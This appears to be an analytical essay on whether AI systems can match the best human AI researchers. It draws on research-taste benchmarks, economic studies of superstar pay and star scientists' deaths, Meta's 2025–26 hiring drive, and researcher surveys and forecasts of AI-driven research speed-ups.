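In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed and designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

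This comparison is closer to the hypothetical company with unlimited AI workers than to a contest between individuals. The agents shared findings as they worked, and they had about ten times as many hours as the two researchers if the researchers worked ordinary weeks. The result shows that many AI workers can outperform two skilled people on a problem with a clear score. It does not measure the ability of any single agent, which could have been well below that of either researcher.

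### Judging research proposals

Anthropic reports that its models still lag well behind people in judging which goals to pursue. This judgment is hard to test because there is usually no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark, uses the opinions of experienced researchers instead. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to say which one an experienced researcher preferred.

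Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions derived from real projects. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

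At first, two researchers comparing a pair of proposals for the same question preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% among confident judgments made after discussion, and it was 77% on the final 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues use this last figure as their measure of expert accuracy. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing would get 50%. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. The newest models tested came out in the summer of 2026, so later ones may do better.

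The gap between 60% and 77% suggests that the models were worse than experienced researchers at this task, but the measurement is not very reliable. A single researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the 92 pairs are not fully independent. Part of the gap also has little to do with taste, because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

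TASTE also can barely measure taste that is better than the experts'. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and every researcher picks it with the same probability a, making mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to equal 77%, a must be about 87%. About 13% of the benchmark's answers would then be wrong, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. That is just ten percentage points more than a typical experienced researcher would match, and with 92 pairs the sampling error alone is four or five points.

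The proposals cover a narrow range of quality. Of the 1,071 scores the researchers gave, only 20 were a 5, the level of a full-time safety researcher's ideas. With so few outstanding proposals, the benchmark can test whether someone recognises a weak idea, but it can do little to test whether they can spot an exceptional one, which might be why companies value their best people.

In transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views on what makes research valuable. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. If experienced people barely agree at first on which ideas are good, either most of these ideas were about equally good or much of what people call taste is personal opinion. In both cases, copying one expert's preferences would add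 less to progress than calling them "taste" implies.

Another approach uses citations instead of human judges, and Baig and colleagues mention several such attempts. In a small trial in 2025, leading models read summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and did poorly at predicting which would gather citations fastest. No human experts took the same test, so the trial can't show how the models compare with people. Citations also depend on fashion, timing and the authors' fame, so a good judge of research could fail to predict them.

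By contrast, the best model beat the human experts on TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn. TasteVal scored the outcomes of experiments on problems with a measurable answer, whereas TASTE scores agreement with people's opinions about research that nobody has carried out. Current models may well have better judgment than experts when results come back quickly and worse judgment when they don't. If so, a company whose progress depends mostly on measurable improvements would benefit much earlier than one that depends on choosing long projects well.

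### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested models on smaller decisions taken from real work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went off in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

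At 129 moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat that choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Even a mediocre adviser should often beat a poor choice. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. In another 127 moments it tested, the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

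A simple model shows how much the selection matters. Suppose an AI and a researcher are equally good, and the quality of each one's choice is an independent draw from the same distribution. The AI's choice will then be better 75% of the time when the researcher's is in the worse half of that distribution, and 25% of the time when it is in the better half. The actual figures, 64% and 20%, are both lower, as one would expect from an AI with somewhat worse judgment than the researchers. This is only a rough guide, because the real moments did not divide neatly into halves, and an AI and a person looking at the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the 64% is compatible with an AI that is worse than the researchers.

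The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments and the selection affected them equally. But no one carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's path had led but had to guess where the alternative would have gone. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions like Claude's. Anthropic did not report how senior the researchers were, so a win could be over a newcomer or one of the company's best researchers.

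### A withdrawn study of top scientists

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) once seemed to show directly how much good judgment is worth when AI supplies the ideas. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have followed 1,018 scientists at a large American company as it gave teams, in random order, an AI tool for discovering materials. According to the paper, the output of the top tenth of scientists rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. The paper's explanation was that top scientists could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while others wasted time on false leads.

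In May 2025, MIT, the author's university, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists whom the author had thanked for guidance, said that no one should rely on its findings. The paper had already spread widely by then, and some discussions of AI and science may still repeat the 81%. The paper provides no evidence for or against the idea that AI helps the best researchers most.

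### Why short tasks may hide the largest differences

Skill gaps look much smaller in tests than in some records of whole careers. The table compares the 90th percentile with the 10th for several kinds of evidence. The figures for lasting differences among developers, for the physicists and for the Brazilian researchers come from fitted lognormal curves.

| Evidence | Quantity | 90th percentile as a multiple of the 10th |
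|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen, lasting differences only | Speed on set programming tasks | 2.5–3.3 |
| Jørgensen, all differences | Speed on set programming tasks | 4.0 |
| Physicists, with luck removed | Impact per paper | 3.3 |
| Brazilian researchers | Articles written in a career | 6.8 |
| Bertolotti and colleagues | Professors' believed productivity | 29–52 |

The same contrast exists within programming. Jørgensen cites Bryan's (2012) study of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%. If productivity varied as much as Jørgensen measured in the group of 494, the top quarter would complete about 47%. Some of Bryan's programmers worked on the system only part of the time, which exaggerates the inequality, but the difference is large enough that tests may not capture everything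 that makes programmers' output unequal.

Speed comparisons leave out developers who fail the task. In one of Jørgensen's groups, only 15 of 100 developers produced an acceptable solution to the hardest task. Among those 15, the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as fast as the 10th, the smallest gap for any of the 21 tasks. Yet this task separated developers more sharply than any other, because 85 of them failed it.

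Short tasks also leave no time for small differences in reliability to build up. A researcher who gets 95% of steps right has only a slight advantage on a single step over one who gets 90% right. But if a project requires every step to be right, the first researcher completes about three times as many 20-step projects and about 26 times as many 60-step projects. A two-year project may have many steps, though real researchers can correct their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

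The evidence that gaps grow with the size of the task is mixed. Jørgensen found larger differences on more complex work. For 16 developers who all had good references and had passed a trial task, the spread on a project that took 41 hours on average was among the largest in the data. Prechelt found no relationship between the length of a task and the gap between the slower and faster halves of participants. If anything, the gap was smaller on longer tasks. However, most of those tasks took only hours, and a long task can even out good and bad days, which would hide some growth in the effect of skill.

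Most importantly, tests on set tasks leave out the choice of problem. To compare developers on the same task, Jørgensen sets everyone's output to one, so only the time they take can differ. This is sensible for programming to a specification, but in research one person might spend a month making a training method 2% more efficient while another spends it on a method that turns out to halve the cost. A test that assigns the problem in advance cannot measure this difference. Testing whether AI has reached the level of a company's best researchers would require letting both choose their own problems, giving them equal computing power and waiting long enough to see which results hold up in larger models.

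## Pay, hiring and the loss of top scientists

No company has published a test like that, but AI companies have offered a few researchers tens of millions of dollars a year. These companies know which of their own projects succeeded and who worked on them, and they are spending their own money, so their offers seem to show that the best researchers are many times better than the rest.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a postdoc earns around $50,000 a year, a typical researcher at a leading AI company about $1 million, and a star researcher more than $30 million. By these estimates, a star earns at least 30 times as much as the typical company researcher and 600 times as much as the postdoc. The figures are rough, and the one for stars comes from news reports.

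Pay on the ladder depends on the employer as well as the researcher. A postdoc who moves to an AI company may get a twentyfold raise without becoming any better at research.

### How a small edge earns a large premium

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, he had noticed that top performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most of the audience can barely tell them apart.

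Part of the explanation is that people will pay a lot for slightly better quality when quantity can't replace it. In Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars*, a surgeon who saves 10% more lives can charge more than 10% extra, because two ordinary operations are no substitute for one good one. But a surgeon can treat only one patient at a time, which limits how much extra the surgeon can earn. A singer's recording can reach every listener at almost no extra cost, so a slightly better singer can take a large part of the market. Pay becomes extremely unequal when quantity can't replace quality and one person can serve many customers at little extra cost. Epoch AI notes that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

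An AI company serves all its users with a handful of models, so an improvement to one model reaches a huge market. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, and a 2% better model would raise that by 2%, or $1 billion a year. If serving the extra customers costs half of that, $500 million is left. If the improvement came from hiring ten excellent researchers instead of the next-best ten, each is worth $50 million a year more than their replacement. At a company with $50 million in annual revenue, the same ten people would be worth only $50,000 a year more each.

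The researchers receive most of this value only if another company would gain nearly as much from hiring them. If only one company were bidding, it would have to pay them little more than they could earn elsewhere.

Epoch AI argues that a company pays one star $30 million instead of hiring 30 people at $1 million each because it can run only a limited number of experiments, so more researchers cannot easily make up for worse choices about which ones to run. The size of the market does not explain this preference. Epoch AI's argument depends on how quickly extra researchers run out of useful things to try.

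Pay can then differ much more than ability. Suppose the same company has enough chips for 1,000 researchers and would lose $20 billion a year in revenue to rivals without their work. The average researcher then produces $20 million a year with their share of the chips, but earns only $1 million because the company can hire another for that amount. Someone 2.5 times as productive would produce $50 million with the same chips. That is $30 million more, so the company would pay them up to $31 million.

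| Productivity compared with an ordinary researcher | Value produced per year | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $1 million |
| 1.5 | $30 million | $11 million |
| 2.5 | $50 million | $31 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $61 million |

The best physicist in a thousand has about four times the median ability, once luck is removed. A gap of that size would justify paying one researcher about 60 times as much as another. This result depends heavily on the assumed value of the chips. If each researcher's share of the chips produced only $5 million, a $30 million salary would imply that its recipient was nearly seven times as productive as an ordinary researcher. Outsiders don't know how much each share produces, so they can't infer ability from pay.

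*Superstars and Mediocrities* (2018), a set of MIT lecture slides, presents a more general version of this result. When the ablest people get the jobs in which ability matters most, earnings are at least as unequal as ability and can be far more so. That would make the pay gap an upper limit on the ability gap. However, the result assumes that employers compete freely and pay people what they are worth, and many employers do not. Salaries within a university department, for example, vary far less than the productivity that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated for professors.

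Pay also reflects the commercial value of a researcher's work, which can be large even when the technical improvement is small. A 2% better model may be worth $1 billion to the company that has it. An AI that matched the best researchers could therefore make its owner very rich while speeding up progress only modestly.

### Secrets, teams, races and mistakes

Stars may also earn more for reasons that have little to do with research skill. Many know the results of expensive experiments that a rival has never run. A rival that hires such a researcher may avoid repeating a $50 million failure, but the knowledge loses its value as the new employer catches up. An AI that only matched the star's ability would not give a company access to other companies' secrets.

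Some of the best-paid researchers manage teams. A manager who makes 50 people 10% more productive adds as much as five extra people, even if the manager's own ideas are ordinary. Epoch AI gives the example of Noam Brown, a well-known researcher who recently described himself as a manager at OpenAI. Management skill would still matter in a company full of AI workers, since someone or something has to direct them, but it is different from having good ideas.

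Competition between companies can raise pay much further. If the first company to automate a large part of human work would earn $1 trillion more than the runner-up, a researcher who raised a company's chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million to that company. Much of that gain would come at a rival's expense. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no social benefit.

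Companies may also overestimate the people they hire. Autor (2026) points out in the March lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that even mediocre talent can earn a large premium if it is hard to discover. An employer takes a risk by hiring an unproven researcher, and if the researcher does well, rivals can bid for them. Few employers want to pay for such trials, so proven researchers are scarce even if ability is not. The company that wins a bidding war is also likely to be the one that overestimated the researcher most. This could be a serious problem in AI, where one success is weak evidence of ability.

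High pay is therefore weak evidence about how much better the best researchers are. It is somewhat stronger evidence that companies cannot replace them with a larger number of ordinary researchers, since otherwise hiring more people would be cheaper. This applies to human teams, which take time to recruit and coordinate. Copies of an AI might work together more easily, though they would still compete for the same chips.

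### When a star scientist dies

Economists have also studied how a star's sudden death affects other scientists, which avoids relying on employers' judgment. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They identified 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties, an average of 47 per star. They matched nearly all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators had not died, and compared the two groups' publications before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles are often cited.

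Coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline became clear after three or four years, and output never recovered. Such a lasting effect is surprising because the typical pair was not close. On average, they had written fewer than three papers together, the last one nine years earlier.

The pattern of losses suggests that coauthors were hurt more by losing the star's ideas than by losing the star's influence. Those whose research was closest in subject to the star's lost the most. Coauthors of heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more, but coauthors of especially well-funded stars did not. It also didn't matter much whether the star had sat on the panels that award government grants. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as putting in a good word with a journal editor.

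A 5% loss across 47 coauthors equals the entire output of about two and a half of them, in addition to whatever the star would have published. Many of the coauthors were strong researchers themselves, since more than a quarter of the scientists in the comparison belonged to the elite group from which the stars came.

The result looks quite different for a whole field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 star scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and others after a long illness. They used keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts to find the small subfields where each star had worked. They then compared these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive, leaving out the stars' own papers.

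After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. They had apparently stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because stars controlled money or journals.

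So a star can be hard for close colleagues to replace but much easier for the field to do without. An AI company might have a similar problem if one respected person decides which experiments get most of the chips. Concentrating the chips this way helps if that person's taste is excellent, but it also leaves promising alternatives untried. Thousands of copies of one AI would not solve this, because they would all have the same blind spots.

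### Dismissals, inventors and new arrivals

When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities in 1933, some departments lost several of their best scientists and others lost none. About 14% of physicists, 13% of chemists and 18% of mathematicians lost their posts within two years. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) uses the differences between departments to measure how much scientists depend on their colleagues. Its data on the scientists who remained in each department cover 1925 to 1938.

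Scientists who lost many colleagues in their own department did no worse than scientists who lost none. The published version, Waldinger (2012), *Peer effects in science*, reports that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of those around them. In the 2009 version, however, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it further. Losing a coauthor had this effect only if the two had collaborated recently.

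A department can decline even if the scientists who remain are as productive as before, because it loses the output of those who left and may not find equally good replacements. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. AI companies depend much more on their equipment than a physics department of the 1930s did, so the relative importance of people and machines may well differ for them.

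Hiring a star seems to affect a department mainly through the people who come afterwards. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology and found that output per scientist rose by 46% after a star arrived. Scientists who were already there gained nothing overall, because losses among those in unrelated areas offset gains among those in related areas. The main change was that later recruits were more than 64% better than those hired before the star. Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about calling the star the cause, since stars may choose departments that are already improving. If the star is the cause, much of the benefit comes from attracting people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. An employer would pay for that, but it adds little to the progress of the field, and an AI of equal ability might not attract recruits in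 the same way.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records to follow American company inventors, most of them not stars, after a co-inventor died prematurely. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues counts 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15%. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect, and the value of working together grew with experience. The decline in patents is larger than the decline Azoulay and colleagues found after the death of a star, though the measures differ and many of the coauthors in their study had hardly worked with the star. Some of the harm to scientists when a star collaborator dies may therefore come from losing a familiar partner, and would occur even if that partner were not a star.

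### Why the losses look small beside the pay

An 8% loss to coauthors is compatible with a 30-fold gap in pay because the two figures measure different things. The studies of deaths and dismissals mostly measure how a star affects other people's work, so they would show no loss for a genius who worked alone. Pay reflects the star's own work, any benefit to colleagues and any advantage over rival companies.

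The stars in the American studies are also less exceptional than the people with $30 million salaries. The stars come from roughly the top 5% of life scientists, while the people with those salaries are a small fraction of the staff at a few very selective companies. Scientists adapt to a loss by finding new collaborators or changing topic, so the studies measure the effect that remains after they have adapted.

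It is unclear how well these results apply to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings on subfields to sciences with a different structure, such as areas of physics where experiments are so expensive that a few very large teams dominate. Leading AI companies are more like those teams than like a medical school, where each professor usually runs a separate laboratory and one person's poor decision wastes only that laboratory's money. At an AI company, one decision about a large training run can affect everyone's work for months, which could make a star's judgment more valuable than the studies of life scientists suggest.

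On the other hand, when a researcher leaves a company, the company keeps its code and experimental results, and colleagues who worked on the same model can often continue the work. The researcher usually joins a competitor and takes some knowledge along, so the industry loses much less than it would if the researcher had died, and it may even gain if that knowledge spreads.

### Meta's hiring drive

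In 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided to rebuild the company's entire AI research group to catch up with competitors. Meta recruited leading researchers, reportedly offering some at OpenAI pay packages worth $100 million. It also invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought in its founder to lead Meta's new AI laboratory, according to Liu (2026), *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

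Zuckerberg has since said that he wanted a small team in which everyone was as strong as possible. Meta selected some of its own best people, recruited others from outside, and gave each researcher a lot of computing power. This is close to a bet that a few excellent people matter more than a large staff.

The new group's first models were the Muse Spark family. In early September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and said it had caught up with its rivals (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On October 12, it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Zuckerberg described as a much larger class of models that "brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

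Independent tests partly supported him. Wonder Full scored 56 that month on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53, and the standard version of Wonder had 52. Some early users were less impressed. Liu quotes an engineer who spent $200 on coding tasks and found the model far behind those of the two leading companies.

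Meta went from well behind to near the front in about 14 months. The new researchers may explain part of this, but Meta changed several other things at the same time. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is $130–145 billion, whereas hiring 50 stars at $30 million a year would cost $1.5 billion, or about 1% of that. Zuckerberg's close involvement and the new management might also have helped the existing staff do better. Methods that only a few companies had mastered in early 2025 were more widely known by late 2026, so any company with enough chips would probably have improved.

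Good researchers and plentiful chips also make each other more valuable, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. One Meta executive said a one-gigawatt computing cluster costs around $15 billion a year to run. Someone who gets 1% more out of such a cluster is worth about $150 million a year, but would be worth far less without it. To isolate the effect of the hires, we would need to compare Meta with a company that had the same chips and new management but kept the old researchers.

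Even a clear success would mostly show that the newcomers could help Meta catch up. People who had already helped build leading models elsewhere knew which approaches worked, so they could save Meta time even if their research taste was no better than that of the people they replaced. Finding improvements that no company has found yet is a harder test of research ability, and Wonder Full came close to the best model but did not surpass it.

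OpenAI was one of the main companies Meta recruited researchers from, yet GPT-6 Astra scored within three points of Wonder Full. This suggests that a leading company can replace people whom a rival considers worth tens of millions of dollars. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI kept many of its best researchers, and we don't know how good its models would have been if the others had stayed.

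## What AI researchers say when asked

No one has tested the research taste of a leading AI company's staff. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest with TasteVal, but they compared AI systems with recruited specialists, not one company's researchers with each other. Forecasters have therefore asked people to estimate the gap between researchers, or to guess how fast research would go in a company very different from any that exists.

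### The best against the median

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed four before they saw the answers.

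The median answer for taste, excluding engineering skill, was 3.25. This is the basis for their claim that a company's best researcher has about three times the taste of its median one. They give no range for either figure. With eight answers, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one or two more respondents could have moved it noticeably.

The answer of 3.25 is close to estimates from data on physicists and software developers, in which the best in a thousand is three to four times as good as the median after a correction for luck. But the respondents did not correct for luck, and they know their colleagues partly through successes that luck may have helped produce.

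A real company has a mixture of people, so it lies between the two imaginary ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it halfway on a log scale, so raising everyone to the level of the best would speed up research 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25). This placement is a guess, and other assumptions give very different figures. Suppose productivity is lognormal, the best of 1,000 people is 6.25 times as productive as the median, and everyone directs an equal share of the chips. The real company would then progress only 1.2 times as fast as the all-median one, and raising everyone to the top would speed it up 5.2 times. If the best person already made every important decision, raising the others would add almost nothing. A speedup of 2.5 times corresponds to a case in between, where top researchers already guide much of what their colleagues do.

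Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could speed up its own development, used the survey to check his assumption that a tenfold increase in effective compute would make AI good enough at research to speed up progress fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Davidson combined the survey with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates an AI at the level of a weaker human expert from one at the level of a stronger expert.

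Davidson first used 2.5 and got a speed-up of only 1.5 times for each tenfold increase. A reader pointed out that the right figure is 6.25, because if copies of a median-level AI have already replaced the staff, upgrading them to a top-level AI takes the company from all-median to all-best. That raised the result to 2.2, still well below four. Davidson concluded that he might have given too much weight to gains in capability. But combined with his other assumptions, 2.2 would mean that doubling the number of AI workers helps more than doubling the effective compute behind each one, which he thought was probably wrong.

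AI Futures has since collected answers from 12 respondents about the 90th-percentile researcher as well as the median and the best. It used them to check whether each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor at every level, as in a lognormal distribution. It compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

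A ratio near one counts against the idea that one researcher is far better than an otherwise equal staff, but it is much weaker evidence against a power law. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, that person has 2.2 times the taste of the 90th-percentile researcher under a lognormal distribution and 2.6 times under a power law. Few people could judge their colleagues precisely enough to tell those two apart.

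### Thirty copies of everyone

These estimates all concern the quality of researchers, while Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) covers their quantity and speed. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have the original's abilities but think 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. The company would therefore have 900 times as much research labour, with the same mix of median and top people.

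The interviewers asked how long a past project would have taken in this company. They then asked how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress, though some researchers chose other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of overall AI progress | Gain from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times over 30 | 15% |
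| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth | Some, but less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times over 60 years' worth | 2–4 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, about 3 times over 10 | 2–5 times |
| 5 | No figure | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5–10 times over 10 | 10–15% |

Even a 20-fold speed-up is small for a 900-fold increase in labour, so none of the five thought that researchers' contributions simply add up. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Faster coding would mostly help small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. It would save less time on large ones, because teams usually find bugs at small scale first.

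Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A company that could afford only GPT-2-sized experiments might have tried the method and dropped it.

The five researchers disagreed most about taste. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, so choosing more of the best ones would help a great deal. They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected it to fade after a few years' worth of progress, while researcher 5 expected it to grow.

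The researchers' answers were not always consistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's estimates for separate improvements, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and got a typical combined speedup of 14 times. When asked directly about the overall pace, the same people typically said about five times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same problem when they multiplied their own guesses for the separate benefits of a superhuman AI researcher. They got a progress multiplier of 417, decided it was too high, and settled on 25.

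They based the 25 on two calculations. In one, they took the typical answer of five from the Forethought interviews, doubled it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplied by 2.5 to account for raising everyone to the level of the best. The result was about 24.

The other calculation started from a poll of six AI safety researchers. With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at 20% to 100% of their current speed, with a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more compute. They then extended it to staff who think 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. This gave a sevenfold speed-up, which they raised to 26 after allowing for extra copies, higher quality and a lack of variety among the copies. They were surprised that the two calculations agreed so well, but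 the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both include the same 2.5 from the survey of eight friends.

The same numbers give a rough estimate for median-level automation. If an all-median company is 2.5 times slower than a real one, 900 times as much median-level labour would speed up software progress about fourfold (5 × 2 ÷ 2.5), compared with about 25-fold for top-level AI. The fourfold estimate is probably too low, because the company would keep its best human researchers to direct the AI workers. On these answers, most of the speed-up comes from AI matching the best researchers, but a large speed-up is possible well before then.

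### Slow corporations

It is hard to imagine a company with 900 times as much labour. Greenblatt and Lifland start their symmetry argument with a company that has much less. They describe three companies with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
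| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one real year in which AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, more and better labour multiplies progress by at least ten. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement, so it should also do so, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would progress much more slowly than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at just the level today's companies have reached.

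One possible explanation is that companies already have a sensible balance of labour and chips. Suppose half of each research cycle is human work and half is waiting for experiments. The cycle would take 5.5 times as long if staff became ten times slower, but would run only 1.8 times as fast if they became ten times faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who work 50 times more slowly than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median researcher. The aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that faster workers would hardly help them. Unless we know how close we are to the limit, we could be in their position. But AI researchers have some idea how close they are. A backlog of experiments waiting for chips, like the one in the Forethought interviews, is evidence that labour is no longer the main constraint, at least in that researcher's work.

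Greenblatt and Lifland also point out that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so progress does not seem to depend on one particular balance of compute and labour. A critic objected that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has not grown in the same way. Greenblatt answered that a company with abundant AI labour could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that smaller scale. Using 1,000 times less training compute would set it back by about four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which Greenblatt thought was acceptable.

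Another criticism is that SlowCorp would do badly for reasons unrelated to the value of labour. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and a week to use them, but today's methods suit companies with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always worked with so few researchers would have automated much more of its work. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that a week is awkwardly short for getting anything done, and suggest allowing two. They also allow for how hard it is to coordinate a large staff. In their comparison, cutting the staff to a fifth does about as much harm as multiplying it by 50 does good, a factor of roughly three each way.

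Unequal productivity raises a more serious problem. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, whereas AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to the level of its best people. If a few researchers produce most of the progress, losing them does great harm, and having many more like them may help much less. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this and offer a more symmetrical version, in which the gap between the median and the best is subtracted from everyone's ability at SlowCorp and added to everyone's at AutomatedCorp. But the best workers at this AutomatedCorp are far better than any human, so the comparison no longer describes AI that merely matches the best people. For AI at that level, the symmetry argument is fairly convincing about speed and numbers but much less so about quality.

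### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how likely a large speed-up is. They surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions. Five of the experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. METR warns that the experts surveyed do not represent AI experts in general.

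Each respondent estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various milestones.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

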